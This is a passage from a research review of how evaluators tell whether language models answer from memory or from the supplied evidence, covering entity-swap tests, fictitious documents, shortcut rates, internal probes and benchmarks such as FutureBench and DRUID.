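If models lose accuracy because they skip reasoning, making them reason more should reduce the loss. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for reasoning effort. From low to medium effort, its accuracy rose from 90.75% to 94.25% on the original documents and from 87.65% to 89.90% on the fictitious ones, so the gap grew from 3.1 to 4.4 points. High effort lowered both scores and left the gap at 4.4. The changes in the gap are not statistically significant, but the gap shows no sign of shrinking.

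OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons step by step, scored 15.0 points higher than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on the original reasoning questions and 12.6 points higher on the fictitious ones. But a model may recall more facts while it reasons, so these results are stronger evidence against skipped reasoning than against recall in general.

### The wrong answers are rarely the original ones

Tighidet and colleagues tested directly whether models skip the reasoning and output a stored answer. If they do, many of their wrong answers on the fictitious versions should match the original answer. The "shortcut rate" measures how often this happens. On reasoning questions, it ranged from 1.0% for OLMo-3-7B-Think to 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and was 2.0% for Claude.

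These figures probably understate the share of errors that match. The researchers explain in an appendix that they calculated the share of matching errors for each question and then averaged over questions, counting a question as zero if the model made no errors on it. They describe this method for a follow-up test, but the main figures seem to use it too. On extraction questions, for example, Claude made 41 errors and had a rate of 1.0%, although even one match in 41 would be 2.4%.

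We can still work out limits for the true share of errors that matched the original answer. Claude's 2.0% over 300 reasoning questions is equivalent to six questions on which all its errors matched. If it made one error on each of the six, 6 of its 325 errors matched, or 2%. If it got all ten versions of each wrong, 60 matched, or about 19%. For the other models, the upper limit is between 3% and 15%.

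Recalled answers can explain at most 2 points of the 7.8-point fall in Claude's accuracy, because they account for no more than 60 errors in its 3,000 answers to these questions.

Another reason to expect few matches is that once Marie Curie has an invented name, nothing prompts the model to recall Poland, even if it answered the original question from memory. A model could therefore have recalled its answers on the original documents and then made ordinary reasoning errors on the fictitious ones.

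To check this, the researchers kept the real names in the documents and changed only the numbers and dates. The shortcut rate for four models was still only 2.0–3.2%. For Claude it was 2.8%, so by the same calculation at most 28% of its errors were original answers. Even with familiar names as a cue, then, models seldom gave the old number or date. But this test can't detect a recalled name, because the original names were still correct.

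### Recalled steps and familiar names

A model can use memory without recalling the final answer. Suppose the question is how many years passed between Marie Curie's birth and her first Nobel Prize. A model might remember that she was born in 1867 and won the prize in 1903, and then only have to subtract. In a fictitious version, it has to find both dates in the document. If it picks a wrong date, its answer won't be 36, so the error doesn't count as a shortcut, even though memory made the original question easier.

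The same can happen when the document keeps her name. If it gives the dates as 1861 and 1899, the correct answer based on the document is 38. A model that recalls her real birth year but takes the year of the prize from the document answers 32, and one that does the reverse answers 42. Both answers mix memory with the evidence, like the Joe Biden answer in ConFiQA, but they are counted as unrelated mistakes when the shortcut rate is calculated.

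*REALHOP* (2026) removed the evidence for one step of a multi-hop question and found that models could still answer correctly, whether by recall or by guessing from the remaining passages. This suggests that models don't need evidence for every step.

#### Are familiar names easier to process?

Familiar names might also help a model keep track of a document, even if it recalls no facts about them. Models split text into pieces called tokens, and an unusual split can lower accuracy even when the words stay the same. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), a random split lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU exam questions from 68.2% to 56.6%, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 3.7 points. Invented names may also be split in unusual ways.

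The number of tokens doesn't seem to be the main problem. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested how accurately models could reproduce a name from their internal representation of it. The name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its length in tokens.

*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) found something similar for names written in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Automatic conversion to Latin letters shortened the names from an average of 16.5 tokens to about 8–10 for a Qwen model, but didn't reliably improve the model's results. The usual Latin spelling did, so familiarity probably matters more than length.

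MemoReason tested whether familiar names help the model and found no such effect. The researchers counted how often each document's names occurred in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data and compared this with the model's loss of accuracy when the names changed. If familiar names help, accuracy should fall more on documents with more common names, but the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). All the documents are about famous topics, however, so perhaps even the rarer names were familiar enough to help.

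Frequency has a clearer effect when a prompt contradicts a stored fact. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models gave the memorized capital more often for countries that people write about more. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such pattern.

Replacing numbers and dates can also lower a model's score. On questions with unchanged answers, replacing only the names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while replacing only the numbers and dates made no significant difference. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, replacing only the numbers and dates lowered the score by 4.5 points, while replacing only the names caused no significant loss. A general difficulty with strange names wouldn't explain the Qwen result.

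### Imaginary entities as a baseline

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, separated the effect of contradicting a model's memory from the effect of giving it something new. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer unaided and wrote three versions of the evidence for each:

- **Supported:** Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights.
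- **Contradicting:** Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights.
- **Imaginary:** The Zogloxians fought for women's rights.

In the imaginary version, the question also asks about the Zogloxians, so the model has no stored answer that could help or interfere.

All the models had near-perfect F1 scores on the supported version and only slightly lower ones on the imaginary version. On the contradicting version, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 out of 100, and so did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. Both models could read a simple sentence about something unfamiliar, so their lower scores on the contradicting version must come from the conflict with memory. The conflict hardly affected Llama 2, Mixtral, or GPT-4 with its other prompt.

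Yet when Basmov and colleagues read the models' errors on the contradicting version, 93% were refusals to answer and only 7% were answers from memory. A model may detect a conflict between the text and its memory and refuse to answer. In that case, memory causes the error, but counting answers from memory doesn't reveal it.

The imaginary version is a useful baseline only for very short texts. In MemoReason, whose documents contain many names, numbers and dates, unfamiliar content lowered accuracy even for extraction. A model may handle one invented name easily but lose track of dozens.

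#### When a conflict raises the score

Memory can also raise the score. Basmov and colleagues rewrote the sentences so that they no longer stated a fact, as in "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights." When asked what the Zogloxians fought for, a model should then respond that the text doesn't give an answer. All the models did much worse on such sentences, even in the imaginary version. In 95% of its errors on the rewritten sentences, ChatGPT answered as if the text had stated the fact.

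On sentences with "might" or "if", most models did best in the contradicting version and worst in the supported one. The conflict made them more likely to decline to answer, which was correct for these sentences. Llama 2 didn't improve, because it more often answered from memory. The effect of a conflict on the score depends on what counts as a right answer, so a tester who looks only for lower scores could miss it.

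### Can internal measurements identify the source?

Since the answers alone leave it uncertain whether the model was recalling, a tester might ask the model to explain them. In the 2026 study by Luo and colleagues, models that followed a false document most often showed "silent adoption", meaning they never mentioned a conflict. GPT-5.4 pointed out conflicts most often. Claude pointed them out far more in the justification it gave the user than in its reasoning, so a model's reasoning can omit a conflict that the model later mentions.

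Researchers have therefore looked for the source inside the model.

#### Attention heads change roles

Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes some of them as "memory heads" and others as "context heads", and shows that removing either kind can change whether a model uses its memory or the context. If heads had fixed roles, a tester could perhaps identify the source of an answer by checking which heads were active.

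Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that these roles can change with the prompt. They switched off heads one at a time in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and measured how the probability of the answer given in the prompt changed. When the prompt contained one false sentence about a country's capital, switching off any of the four most influential heads raised that probability by 0.11–0.18. When a coherent paragraph supported the false answer, switching off two of the same four heads lowered it by 0.13 and 0.17.

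The effects of several heads aren't additive either. With the coherent paragraph, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.24 when Li and colleagues switched off the three most helpful heads, but only to 0.14 when they switched off ten. A head's role seems to depend on what the rest of the model is doing, so its activity alone doesn't identify the source of the answer.

#### Reading the answer layer by layer

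In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé and colleagues looked at where in the network a model settles on either the false capital in the prompt or the remembered one. They used the logit lens, which converts the output of each layer into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. In every model family, a clear preference for either answer appeared only in the second half of the network.

This locates the outcome of the conflict but doesn't explain what produced it. It also works only if the two sources give different answers.

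#### What a model's report of its source depends on

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied cases where the document and the model's own knowledge give the same answer. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, such as what the capital of France is, and after each answer asked the model whether its source was "context" or "knowledge". If the document said that the capital is Paris, the model answered Paris and reported context. If the document was about something else, it answered Paris and reported knowledge. The researchers kept only the runs that followed this pattern, over 90% of them in most conditions.

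After the model had answered but before they asked about the answer's source, they changed the model's key-value cache, which stores vectors for each token so that later tokens can draw on them.

Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the report, even though the model could quote the new document. So the model wasn't simply rereading the document to check for the answer. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cache for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every report matched the run that the copied cache came from, so the report depends on something the model stored while answering.

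In the two smaller models, the researchers found directions in the cache that separate the two kinds of run. Shifting the stored values along these directions reversed 98.9–100% of the reports, while random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

Shifting the values during answering could also change the answer. When the document gave Tokyo as the answer and the instructions were to use the document, a shift towards memory changed the answer to the remembered one in 71% of cases for one model and 51% for the other. When the instructions were to use memory, a shift towards the document changed the answer to the document's in 85% and 73% of cases. What the model stores is therefore connected with how it chooses a source.

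But the stored information may record only that a supporting document was present. A model could read that the capital of France is Paris, recall Paris anyway, and still report that its answer came from the context. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish between having evidence available and using it. The model's reports were consistent in this simple setting, but no independent evidence confirms that they were true.

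#### Averages and single answers

Other methods have the same difficulty with single answers. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on documents that were in its training data with its activity on documents that were not. The activity differs on average, but that can't establish whether the model used its memory for a particular answer, because it may still get the answer by reading a document it saw in training.

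Context attribution methods estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to an answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested them on material where the researchers controlled whether the information came from the prompt or from training. All the methods performed near chance at telling the two sources apart.

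## Can the swap itself cause the error?

The test depends on the edit changing the answer and nothing else. A program that replaces "Poland" with "Chile" throughout a passage about Marie Curie may leave mentions of "Polish", the złoty and the Vistula. If a model then fails to answer "Chile", these contradictions may be the cause, so the error is weak evidence of whether the model recalls or reasons.

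### How good are automatic replacements?

Longpre and colleagues rated samples of 80–100 of their own swapped questions for each way of choosing the replacement answer. They judged fluency by whether the new answer fitted the passage grammatically. To check correctness, they highlighted the words in the passage that answered the question and compared them with the intended answer.

| Replacement | Fluent | Correct |
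|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | 98% | 91% |
| Wikidata entity of the same type (popularity substitution) | 98% | 87% |
| Another name for the same entity (alias substitution) | 86% | 80% |
| Random answer of the same type (corpus substitution) | 84% | 82% |
| Random answer of a different type (type swap) | 16% | not rated |

Corpus substitution, which produced the main results of the 2021 study, lowered correctness by 9 points. Some of that drop could be chance, because the samples were small, and the raters had designed the method. If the whole drop is real, about one question in eleven lost its intended answer. On the question set where 36% of the reader's answers matched neither the original nor the substitute, losses at this rate could explain about a quarter of those answers.

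Longpre and colleagues read 40 such answers by hand, and their results support the same conclusion. About a third of the answers were not reading errors. Five were another form of the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", three were another form of the original, and five were different answers that the passage also supported. For example, one question asked where Abby went to college, and the program had replaced Louisiana State with Canberra. But the passage also mentioned a master's degree from Georgia State, and the model answered Georgia State.

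Many odd replacements come from sorting answers into only five types. "1000 sq metres" and "3.2 million" are both numbers, so one edited passage states that there are "1000 sq metres farmers" in the United States. The model instead answered 757,900, the number of agricultural workers, which is a count of people. Chen and colleagues describe a question that asks which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving, with "Heartbreak Hotel" as the new answer. In another example of theirs, 1936 replaces 1995 as the year the Bills won their division, although the team did not exist in 1936. Finer types would prevent the first two errors, and rules like MemoReason's, which keep dates in order and numbers near their original values, would help with the third.

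Another remedy is to let a language model choose the replacement. Shaier and colleagues hide the answer in the passage and have DistilBERT, a small language model, suggest up to ten words for the gap. These suggestions should fit the sentence better than a random name. They also cite a 2022 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that models scored about 3–4 F1 points worse on passages with conflicting entities, and that such replacements can affect the grammar. Bad grammar could cause most of a drop that small.

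A tester can't read every swapped question, but the model's confidence may help decide which ones to read. When Longpre and colleagues' model gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute, its confidence had usually been higher with the original passage (in 77–87% of cases, depending on the question set). A large drop in confidence may therefore mean that the swap damaged the question, though it may also mean that the new passage conflicts with the model's memory.

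### Changing the name without changing the fact

Alias substitution replaces the answer in a passage with another name for the same entity, so it shows how much harm an edit does when the facts stay the same. After the edit, Longpre and colleagues' reader model gave neither name for at least 15% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

In a sample of 40 of these answers, 17 were also right. Sixteen were further variants of the original answer that the strict exact-match scoring had rejected, and one was a different correct answer. If the sample is typical, the harmless edit still made the reader miss about 9% of the questions. Accuracy after a harmless edit is a better baseline for a swap test than accuracy on the intact passage. If a model loses 9% of its answers when a name changes and 30% when the fact changes too, only the remaining 21 points can come from the new fact.

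But the aliases were sometimes wrong, so 9% may be too high. One question asks what lies east of the Jordan River, and its answer is Jordan. In the edited passage, the river became "the His Airness River". His Airness is a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan, so the program probably confused the country with the player. It also replaced "Jordan" in the river's name, while the question still asked about the Jordan River. Errors like this may be why alias substitution scored lowest on correctness, although it was meant to be the gentlest edit.

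A tester who wants this baseline should therefore check the aliases by hand and leave any mention that is part of a longer name unchanged. A few hundred questions are enough to estimate how often the harmless edit itself causes errors.

### Obscure and absurd substitutes

The choice of substitute affects the result even when the edit is clean. To test the effect of fame, Longpre and colleagues ranked people in Wikidata by their Wikipedia page views and split them into five equal groups. They then made five versions of each question whose answer is a person, each with a new name from a different group.

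When the model had seen a question's answer in training, it gave the substitute more often if the new person was more famous, and more often gave the original answer or something else if the person was obscure. On questions with unseen answers, fame made no consistent difference. A famous name may be easier to reproduce, or the model may have been more likely to give it even before reading the passage. In the second case, some of the answers that seem to follow the passage come partly from memory. Choosing substitutes about as famous as the original answers would keep this effect from varying between questions.

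In type swaps, when text replaced a date or number, the reader still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. Longpre and colleagues plot this result as a memorization ratio, so the 83% probably excludes answers that were neither the original nor the substitute. The reader gave the substitute more often when the original answer was a name.

When the swap puts "the United Nations" where the question asks for a year, the passage contains no usable answer, and a remembered year is the best one available. The 83% is therefore not evidence of how strongly the reader favors memory over the passage. The ratio was low on questions whose answers the reader had not seen in training, presumably because it had no remembered answer. In a sample of 40 type-swap answers that were neither the original nor the substitute, the reader had made up 26.

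Longpre and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may partly protect against people who plant obvious falsehoods in a document collection. Absurd swaps are useful for testing that, but mixing them with plausible ones raises the memorization ratio for a reason that has little to do with ordinary reading. ClashEval avoids this problem by grading its alterations and reporting results for each size of change separately.

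### Traces of the original answer

In a system that reads many passages, the program has to change the answer in all of them. Chen and colleagues measured what happens when it doesn't. Their reader received 100 passages per question, and on Natural Questions about 17 of them contained the answer. The table shows what the reader answered when they replaced the name in all of these passages, or in all but the few it paid most attention to. The ratios in the last three rows are calculated from the other two columns.

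| Passages left unchanged | Original answer | Substitute answer | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 41.3% | 33.1% | 56% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 12.4% | 85% |
| 5 | 78.5% | 6.0% | 93% |

One missed passage was enough to raise the ratio from 3.6% to 56%, although the reader may simply have read the answer there.

This is close to the worst case, because the unchanged passages were the ones that mattered most to the reader model. Changing a random quarter of the passages switched the answer on 8% of questions, but changing the top-ranked quarter switched it on about 30%. A leftover in a low-ranked passage should therefore do less harm.

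When Chen and colleagues changed a random half of the passages, the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. The researchers attribute this preference to memory, but the unaltered passages may also have made more sense. They repeated the test on 448 questions with substitutes that are correct under another reading of the question, and the figures were 51% and 28%, almost the same as with random names. So the oddness of random names is probably not the main reason for the preference, although even a sensible new answer may clash with a passage written around the old one.

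Merely mentioning the old answer can affect a model's response. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, gave models passages that contradicted their unaided answers. In one experiment, they added the model's earlier wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, Llama 2 7B then kept that answer 12.0% of the time, up from 0.4%. The rate rose on all six question sets, by 4.4–11.6 points. Memory may not explain the whole rise, because a model might sometimes repeat any name placed just before the question.

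To remove such traces, the program should search every passage for all forms of the original answer, including abbreviations and adjectives such as "Polish". Making the changes after retrieval, as Chen and colleagues did, is also safer, because a new name in the document collection could affect which passages the search finds. A second model can then list every answer that the edited passages still support.

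### Swaps that contradict each other

A different problem arises when many swapped questions share one graph database. Suppose the Curie question places Warsaw in Chile, while another question asks for the country where Chopin was educated and relies on Warsaw being in Poland. The database then lists both countries for Warsaw. If a search returns both, a model can read the evidence correctly and still answer Poland to the Curie question.

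*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) measured how common such clashes are. The researchers sampled 1,000 questions from ConFiQA's Multi-hop Reasoning part, where each question has an original and an altered chain of triples. They wanted one database for all the questions, with only one value for each pair of subject and relation. An optimization program searched for the largest number of questions that could use their altered chains and found 356. The other 644 had to keep their original facts, so an altered chain could clash with either another altered chain or an original one.

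ConFiQA draws on popular Wikipedia topics, so its questions probably share many entities. A set about obscure subjects might have fewer clashes. A swap is easier to fit in when few other questions mention the same entity, so selection probably favours less connected subjects, and the 356 questions may not be typical.

The rule also misses some contradictions. A database that lists Warsaw in both Chile and the European Union would pass, because the two facts use different relations. The rule may also be too strict for relations that allow several values, such as citizenship, since a person can be a citizen of two countries.

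The researchers used the same selection to compare their system, which looks up triples, with Search-R1, which searches text. Their system did much better than Search-R1 after the changes. But they had checked only the labelled triples for contradictions, while Search-R1 searched full passages, which included a lot of other description where contradictions could remain. Some of Search-R1's disadvantage may therefore come from the test.

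Giving each question its own small graph, as Dell'Oro did, removes the clashes but also the difficulty of searching a large database. If the large database is part of what the tester wants to study, the tester can keep it and apply the swap throughout. Warsaw would then be in Chile for every question, and the tester would recalculate all the answers that depend on its location.

### Edited passages and rewritten ones

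Xie and colleagues found that models often kept their original answers when given edited passages but readily accepted passages that ChatGPT had written from scratch. They attribute the difference to coherence. In their example, a program replaces "Washington D.C." with "London", producing the statement that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The country and the monument both point to the old answer, so there was good reason to doubt the edited sentence.

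By contrast, one passage that ChatGPT wrote makes Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cites the French government's official website and places the royal palace in Néma. ChatGPT's passages therefore differ from the other kind not only in coherence but also in offering reasons to believe the claim. When ChatGPT received passages for both answers, it chose the substitute answer 56.7% of the time, but only 18.8% of the time when the researchers cut the passage supporting it down to the bare answer. Cutting down the other passage made almost no difference. A test that uses rewritten passages may therefore measure how easily a model is persuaded.

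A separate program also discarded new passages that did not clearly support their answer. This removed about half of the remaining questions for Vicuna-33B, one of the smaller models.

A more serious problem is that many of the new passages were true. When a model's unaided answer was wrong, the researchers substituted the real answer. For example, one model had named Martin Ransohoff as producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the new passage correctly named Otto Preminger. ChatGPT had answered 44.4% of the questions wrongly without evidence, so a large share of its new passages were probably true. A model may accept a true correction more readily than a falsehood, however the passage is written. Separate results for true and false passages would show how much of the contrast comes from coherence.

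Still, the researchers' analysis of the remaining failures supports their main point. They looked at 50 cases where a model kept its own answer despite a rewritten passage. In 34 of them, the failure was due to a flawed test item. The passage was ambiguous or contradicted common sense too plainly to be acceptable, or the question itself hinted at the answer.

These models are from 2023, but plausibility still made a large difference to GPT-5.2 in Sun, Bai and Dredze's 2025 test.

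### Comparison with real documents

Swapped evidence can also differ from the evidence a model is given in real use. Kortukov and colleagues used unedited passages in their main experiment. They first asked models questions from six datasets without supplying any evidence, and kept the questions where the model was wrong and the real passage contradicted its answer. They then supplied the passage and sorted the new answers as correct, unchanged, or wrong in a new way.

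Models kept their old answer in only 0.1–6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. Llama 2 7B kept it in 1.6% of cases on average, while 77.0% of its answers were correct and 21.3% were wrong in some other way. Its memorization ratio was about 2%, compared with nearly 30% for the 2021 reader on the questions it had trained on.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models rarely ignore documents in realistic conditions. But unlike the 2021 test, theirs uses natural text, true evidence and newer models. Also, when a model answers wrongly without the document, it is often only guessing, and it should give up a guess more easily than a fact it knows well. The low rate therefore doesn't show that natural text alone would have removed the effect found in 2021.

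Their figures do help to interpret answers that are neither the original nor the substitute. Llama 2 7B gave such answers about a fifth of the time with unedited passages, so many of them in a swap test may be misreadings. However, these questions were probably harder than average, since the model had already got them wrong once.

Tests on natural text also exposed an error in which a model chooses a familiar name from several in the passage. A thorough swap would miss this error because it removes the old answer from the text. For example, one passage names Coldplay as the main act of a Super Bowl halftime show and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model answered Beyoncé both without the passage and with it. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong answer given without the passage appeared in the passage in 32–88% of the cases where the model kept that answer, compared with 5–28% of all cases. Hiding the old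 answer reduced the rate of unchanged answers by at most 1.8 points and did not generally make the models more accurate, so some of them seem to have had trouble with the passage anyway.

#### How common are such conflicts?

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compares artificial evidence with what a search engine returns. Its dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. The 1,329 claims come from seven fact-checking sources, and the evidence consists of the fact-checkers' own summaries and the best-matching paragraphs from Google and Bing results. Two people labelled each pair by whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

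Half of the evidence in DRUID was insufficient or took no clear position. Swap tests rarely include such evidence, because each passage is supposed to contain an answer. Hagström and colleagues also examined CounterFact, an artificial dataset built from short templates. Its evidence for a false claim repeats the claim, and in 97.41% of cases it contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B judged without evidence. They report that such conflicts are much rarer in DRUID, that models seldom move away from what real evidence supports, and that artificial data exaggerates this reaction.

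DRUID's rates may not carry over to question answering, because it tests whether a model can judge claims, and its claims are ones that somebody thought worth checking. Conflicts that are rare in practice can also still be worth studying under controlled conditions. But the comparison shows that a score on swapped questions can't be used to estimate how often a deployed system will fail.

Conflicts between documents are more common. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), annotators read up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous. About 25% of the questions had results that supported different answers, and 10% had at least three answers. The 25% is approximate because only one person labelled each question, and when one of the researchers checked 50 of them, the two agreed moderately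 on whether there was a conflict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The most common disagreements were over names, times and places, so in that respect swapping one name for another imitates a natural conflict quite well. A tester could also collect natural conflicts by comparing old and new versions of Wikipedia for facts that have changed. Chen and colleagues did this with versions from 2018 and 2021 but obtained only 55 usable questions. Current models have newer training data, so testing them would require more recent changes.

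### Plausible or strange?

Making a substitute answer more plausible risks making it true as well. Liu and colleagues searched for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album and found results pointing to 2003 and to 2011. The 2003 release was probably a mixtape, so either date could be right depending on what counts as an album. If a tester replaced one date with the other in a passage, a model could give the new date from memory and appear to have followed the passage.

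Letting a language model fill the gap, as Shaier and colleagues did, carries the same risk. They removed only suggestions identical to the original answer, so "Europe" would pass as a replacement in "Warsaw is in ...", even though it is true and does not contradict the original answer.

A false substitute can also make the result unclear if the model already associates it with the question. Curie spent most of her life in France, so France is a poor replacement for Poland. A model that answers France may have taken it from the altered triple or merely associated it with Curie. The tester can ask the question several times without evidence and discard any substitute the model gives. This won't catch every association, since a name that never comes up unprompted may still become more likely once the prompt mentions Curie.

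Realistic substitutes do not always make a model follow the evidence more, either. When Chen and colleagues changed every passage, their reader model gave the original answer to 5.8% of questions with substitutes that were correct under another interpretation of the question, and to 2.4% with random names. The rate was 14.6% with answers that were correct at another date, but that was only eight of 55 questions. They attribute the difference to the questions that had realistic substitutes, because more of those questions had answers that the reader had seen in training.

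Invented names avoid both problems, but a model may have trouble reproducing an unfamiliar name even if it processed the passage correctly. Dell'Oro's meaningless strings are the extreme case of such names.

Using two substitutes for each question would help separate these effects. One could be a real entity of the same specific type and similar fame, with no known connection to the subject, and the other an invented name of ordinary length. A model that answers with the real name but not the invented one probably has trouble with unfamiliar names. If it answers with only the invented name, it may have learned enough about the real entity to reject the claim as false. Replacing the original answer in the same passage with an alias would show how often the model fails when the edit changes no facts.

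## When the evidence is false, is following it the right answer?

Suppose the swap is clean, and a model is given text stating that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is in Chile. If it answers that she was born in Poland, the tester still has to decide whether that is a mistake. Researchers use two standards to judge such answers.

Under the faithfulness standard, the right answer is the one the evidence supports. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) expect a faithful model to give the facts in the text even if it has memorized different ones, and to decline if the text doesn't contain the answer. FaithEval applied this standard by counting "wood is magnetic" as correct.

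Under the factual accuracy standard, the right answer is the true one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the ability to meet it "situated faithfulness", a confusing name because it sometimes requires a model to contradict its evidence. They ask each question once with a true document and once with a false one, then average the results:

SF = (accuracy with true documents + accuracy with false documents) / 2

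If half the documents are true and half are false, a model that knows 60% of the answers can score at most 80% overall, by getting 100% right with true documents and 60% with false ones. A model that always follows the document gets 100% with true documents and 0% with false ones, or 50% overall. A model that ignores the documents and answers from memory does better, with 60%. Under the faithfulness standard, the model that always follows the document would get full marks.

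| Response to the Chile swap | Faithfulness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Right | Wrong |
| Poland | Wrong | Right |
| "Unknown" | Wrong | No credit, but better than Chile if wrong answers lose points |
| "Poland, though the facts provided place Warsaw in Chile" | Wrong, unless the tester gives credit for reporting the evidence | Right |

Answering Poland can take more reasoning than answering Chile. A model might join the two triples, arrive at Chile, remember that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, conclude that a triple is wrong and answer Poland. The memorization ratio counts this answer the same as one from a model that never read the triples.

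Some evidence suggests that models judge what they read. Luo and colleagues gave five models realistic writing tasks based on false documents and had the models rate how plausible each document was. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. In the same researchers' multiple-choice test, every model kept its own answer more often when it mentioned the conflict. This doesn't prove that noticing the conflict caused the model to keep its answer, because a model can make up a justification for an answer it recalled. But the result makes it hard to count every time a model keeps its own answer as a failure to reason.

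### FutureBench: the same passages under different instructions

Lai and Huang built FutureBench to test how much a model's choice of source depends on its instructions. It has 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length: a true one, a false one that supports a planted answer, and an insufficient one that lacks the answer. Each model is also tested without a passage. Answers are always scored on factual accuracy, even when the prompt tells the model to prefer the passage.

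The two main prompts are Baseline and Verify. Baseline tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believes if they conflict. Verify tells the model to check first whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer based mainly on the passage or decline to answer.

The Verify prompt often made models more likely to follow false evidence, even though it sounds safer. One question was whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. Given a false passage naming Julian Castro, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under Baseline but answered Castro under Verify.

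The table covers 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' training data ended. It also includes a third prompt, Adversarial-Aware, which warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and instructs the model to prioritize its own knowledge. The figures for that prompt are calculated from separate results for known and unknown questions.

| Model | False answers: Baseline | False answers: Verify | False answers: Adversarial-Aware | Correct with true passage: Baseline | Correct with true passage: Verify |
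|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 53% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 64% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 66% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 22% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 25% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

Verify mostly displaced answers the models already had. On questions that o4-mini could answer unaided, its rate of false answers rose by 60 percentage points, compared with 41 on the rest. For GPT-5.1, the increases were 37 and 14 points. For the other three models, the rate rose on questions they could answer unaided but barely changed on the rest, where it was already over 90%.

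Verify makes the passage the primary basis for the answer, so a tester using the faithfulness standard would see o4-mini's change from 33.9% to 87.0% as a large improvement. The loss of 18 to 30 points with true passages is harder to defend, because those passages support the true answer. Of the 550 correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost, 536 became abstentions.

The check also seems to have been poor at telling true passages from false ones. o4-mini answered 877 questions correctly under Baseline with both the true and the false passage. On 195 of those questions, it accepted the false passage under Verify but declined to answer from the true one. Some true passages may have mentioned the right answer without clearly supporting it, since the automatic check of the passages only required them to contain it.

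#### Events after the training data ended

Another 1,802 questions concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' training data ended. Without a passage, the six models tested on these questions answered only 1.3–10.0% correctly, so Verify had little knowledge to displace. Verify raised the rate of false answers only for o4-mini, from 80.5% to 94.2%. The rate fell by 4 to 12 points for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly because these models declined to answer more often, and hardly changed for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. With true passages, Verify lowered all six models' accuracy by 2.5 to 19.5 points.

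GPT-4.1 mini also often answered when the passage was insufficient. Under Baseline, it declined to answer only 27% of the newer questions when the passage lacked the answer, although it could answer fewer than 5% of them unaided. Most of the answers it gave must have been wrong, unless the passages contained very good hints.

#### Was it the check or the priority?

Lai and Huang tested the two parts of Verify separately by running another prompt, Passage-first, on the newest 902 questions. Passage-first has an instruction to prefer the passage but includes no request for a check. All five models tested gave more false answers with Passage-first than with Baseline, and o4-mini's rate rose from 82.3% to 97.3%. Verify produced fewer false answers than Passage-first, by 1.8 percentage points for o4-mini and 17.5 for Llama 4 Maverick.

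So the instruction to prefer the passage probably causes the harm, and the check offsets some of it. But the prompts also differ in other ways. If the passage is insufficient, Passage-first lets the model answer from its own knowledge, while Verify tells it to decline.

Adversarial-Aware restored most of the correct answers lost to false passages on the older questions. GPT-5.1 had switched from the correct answer to the planted one on 552 questions under Verify, and it answered 546 of them correctly under Adversarial-Aware. o4-mini recovered 611 of 707. The knowledge was therefore still available to the models when they gave the planted answers. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline for every model.

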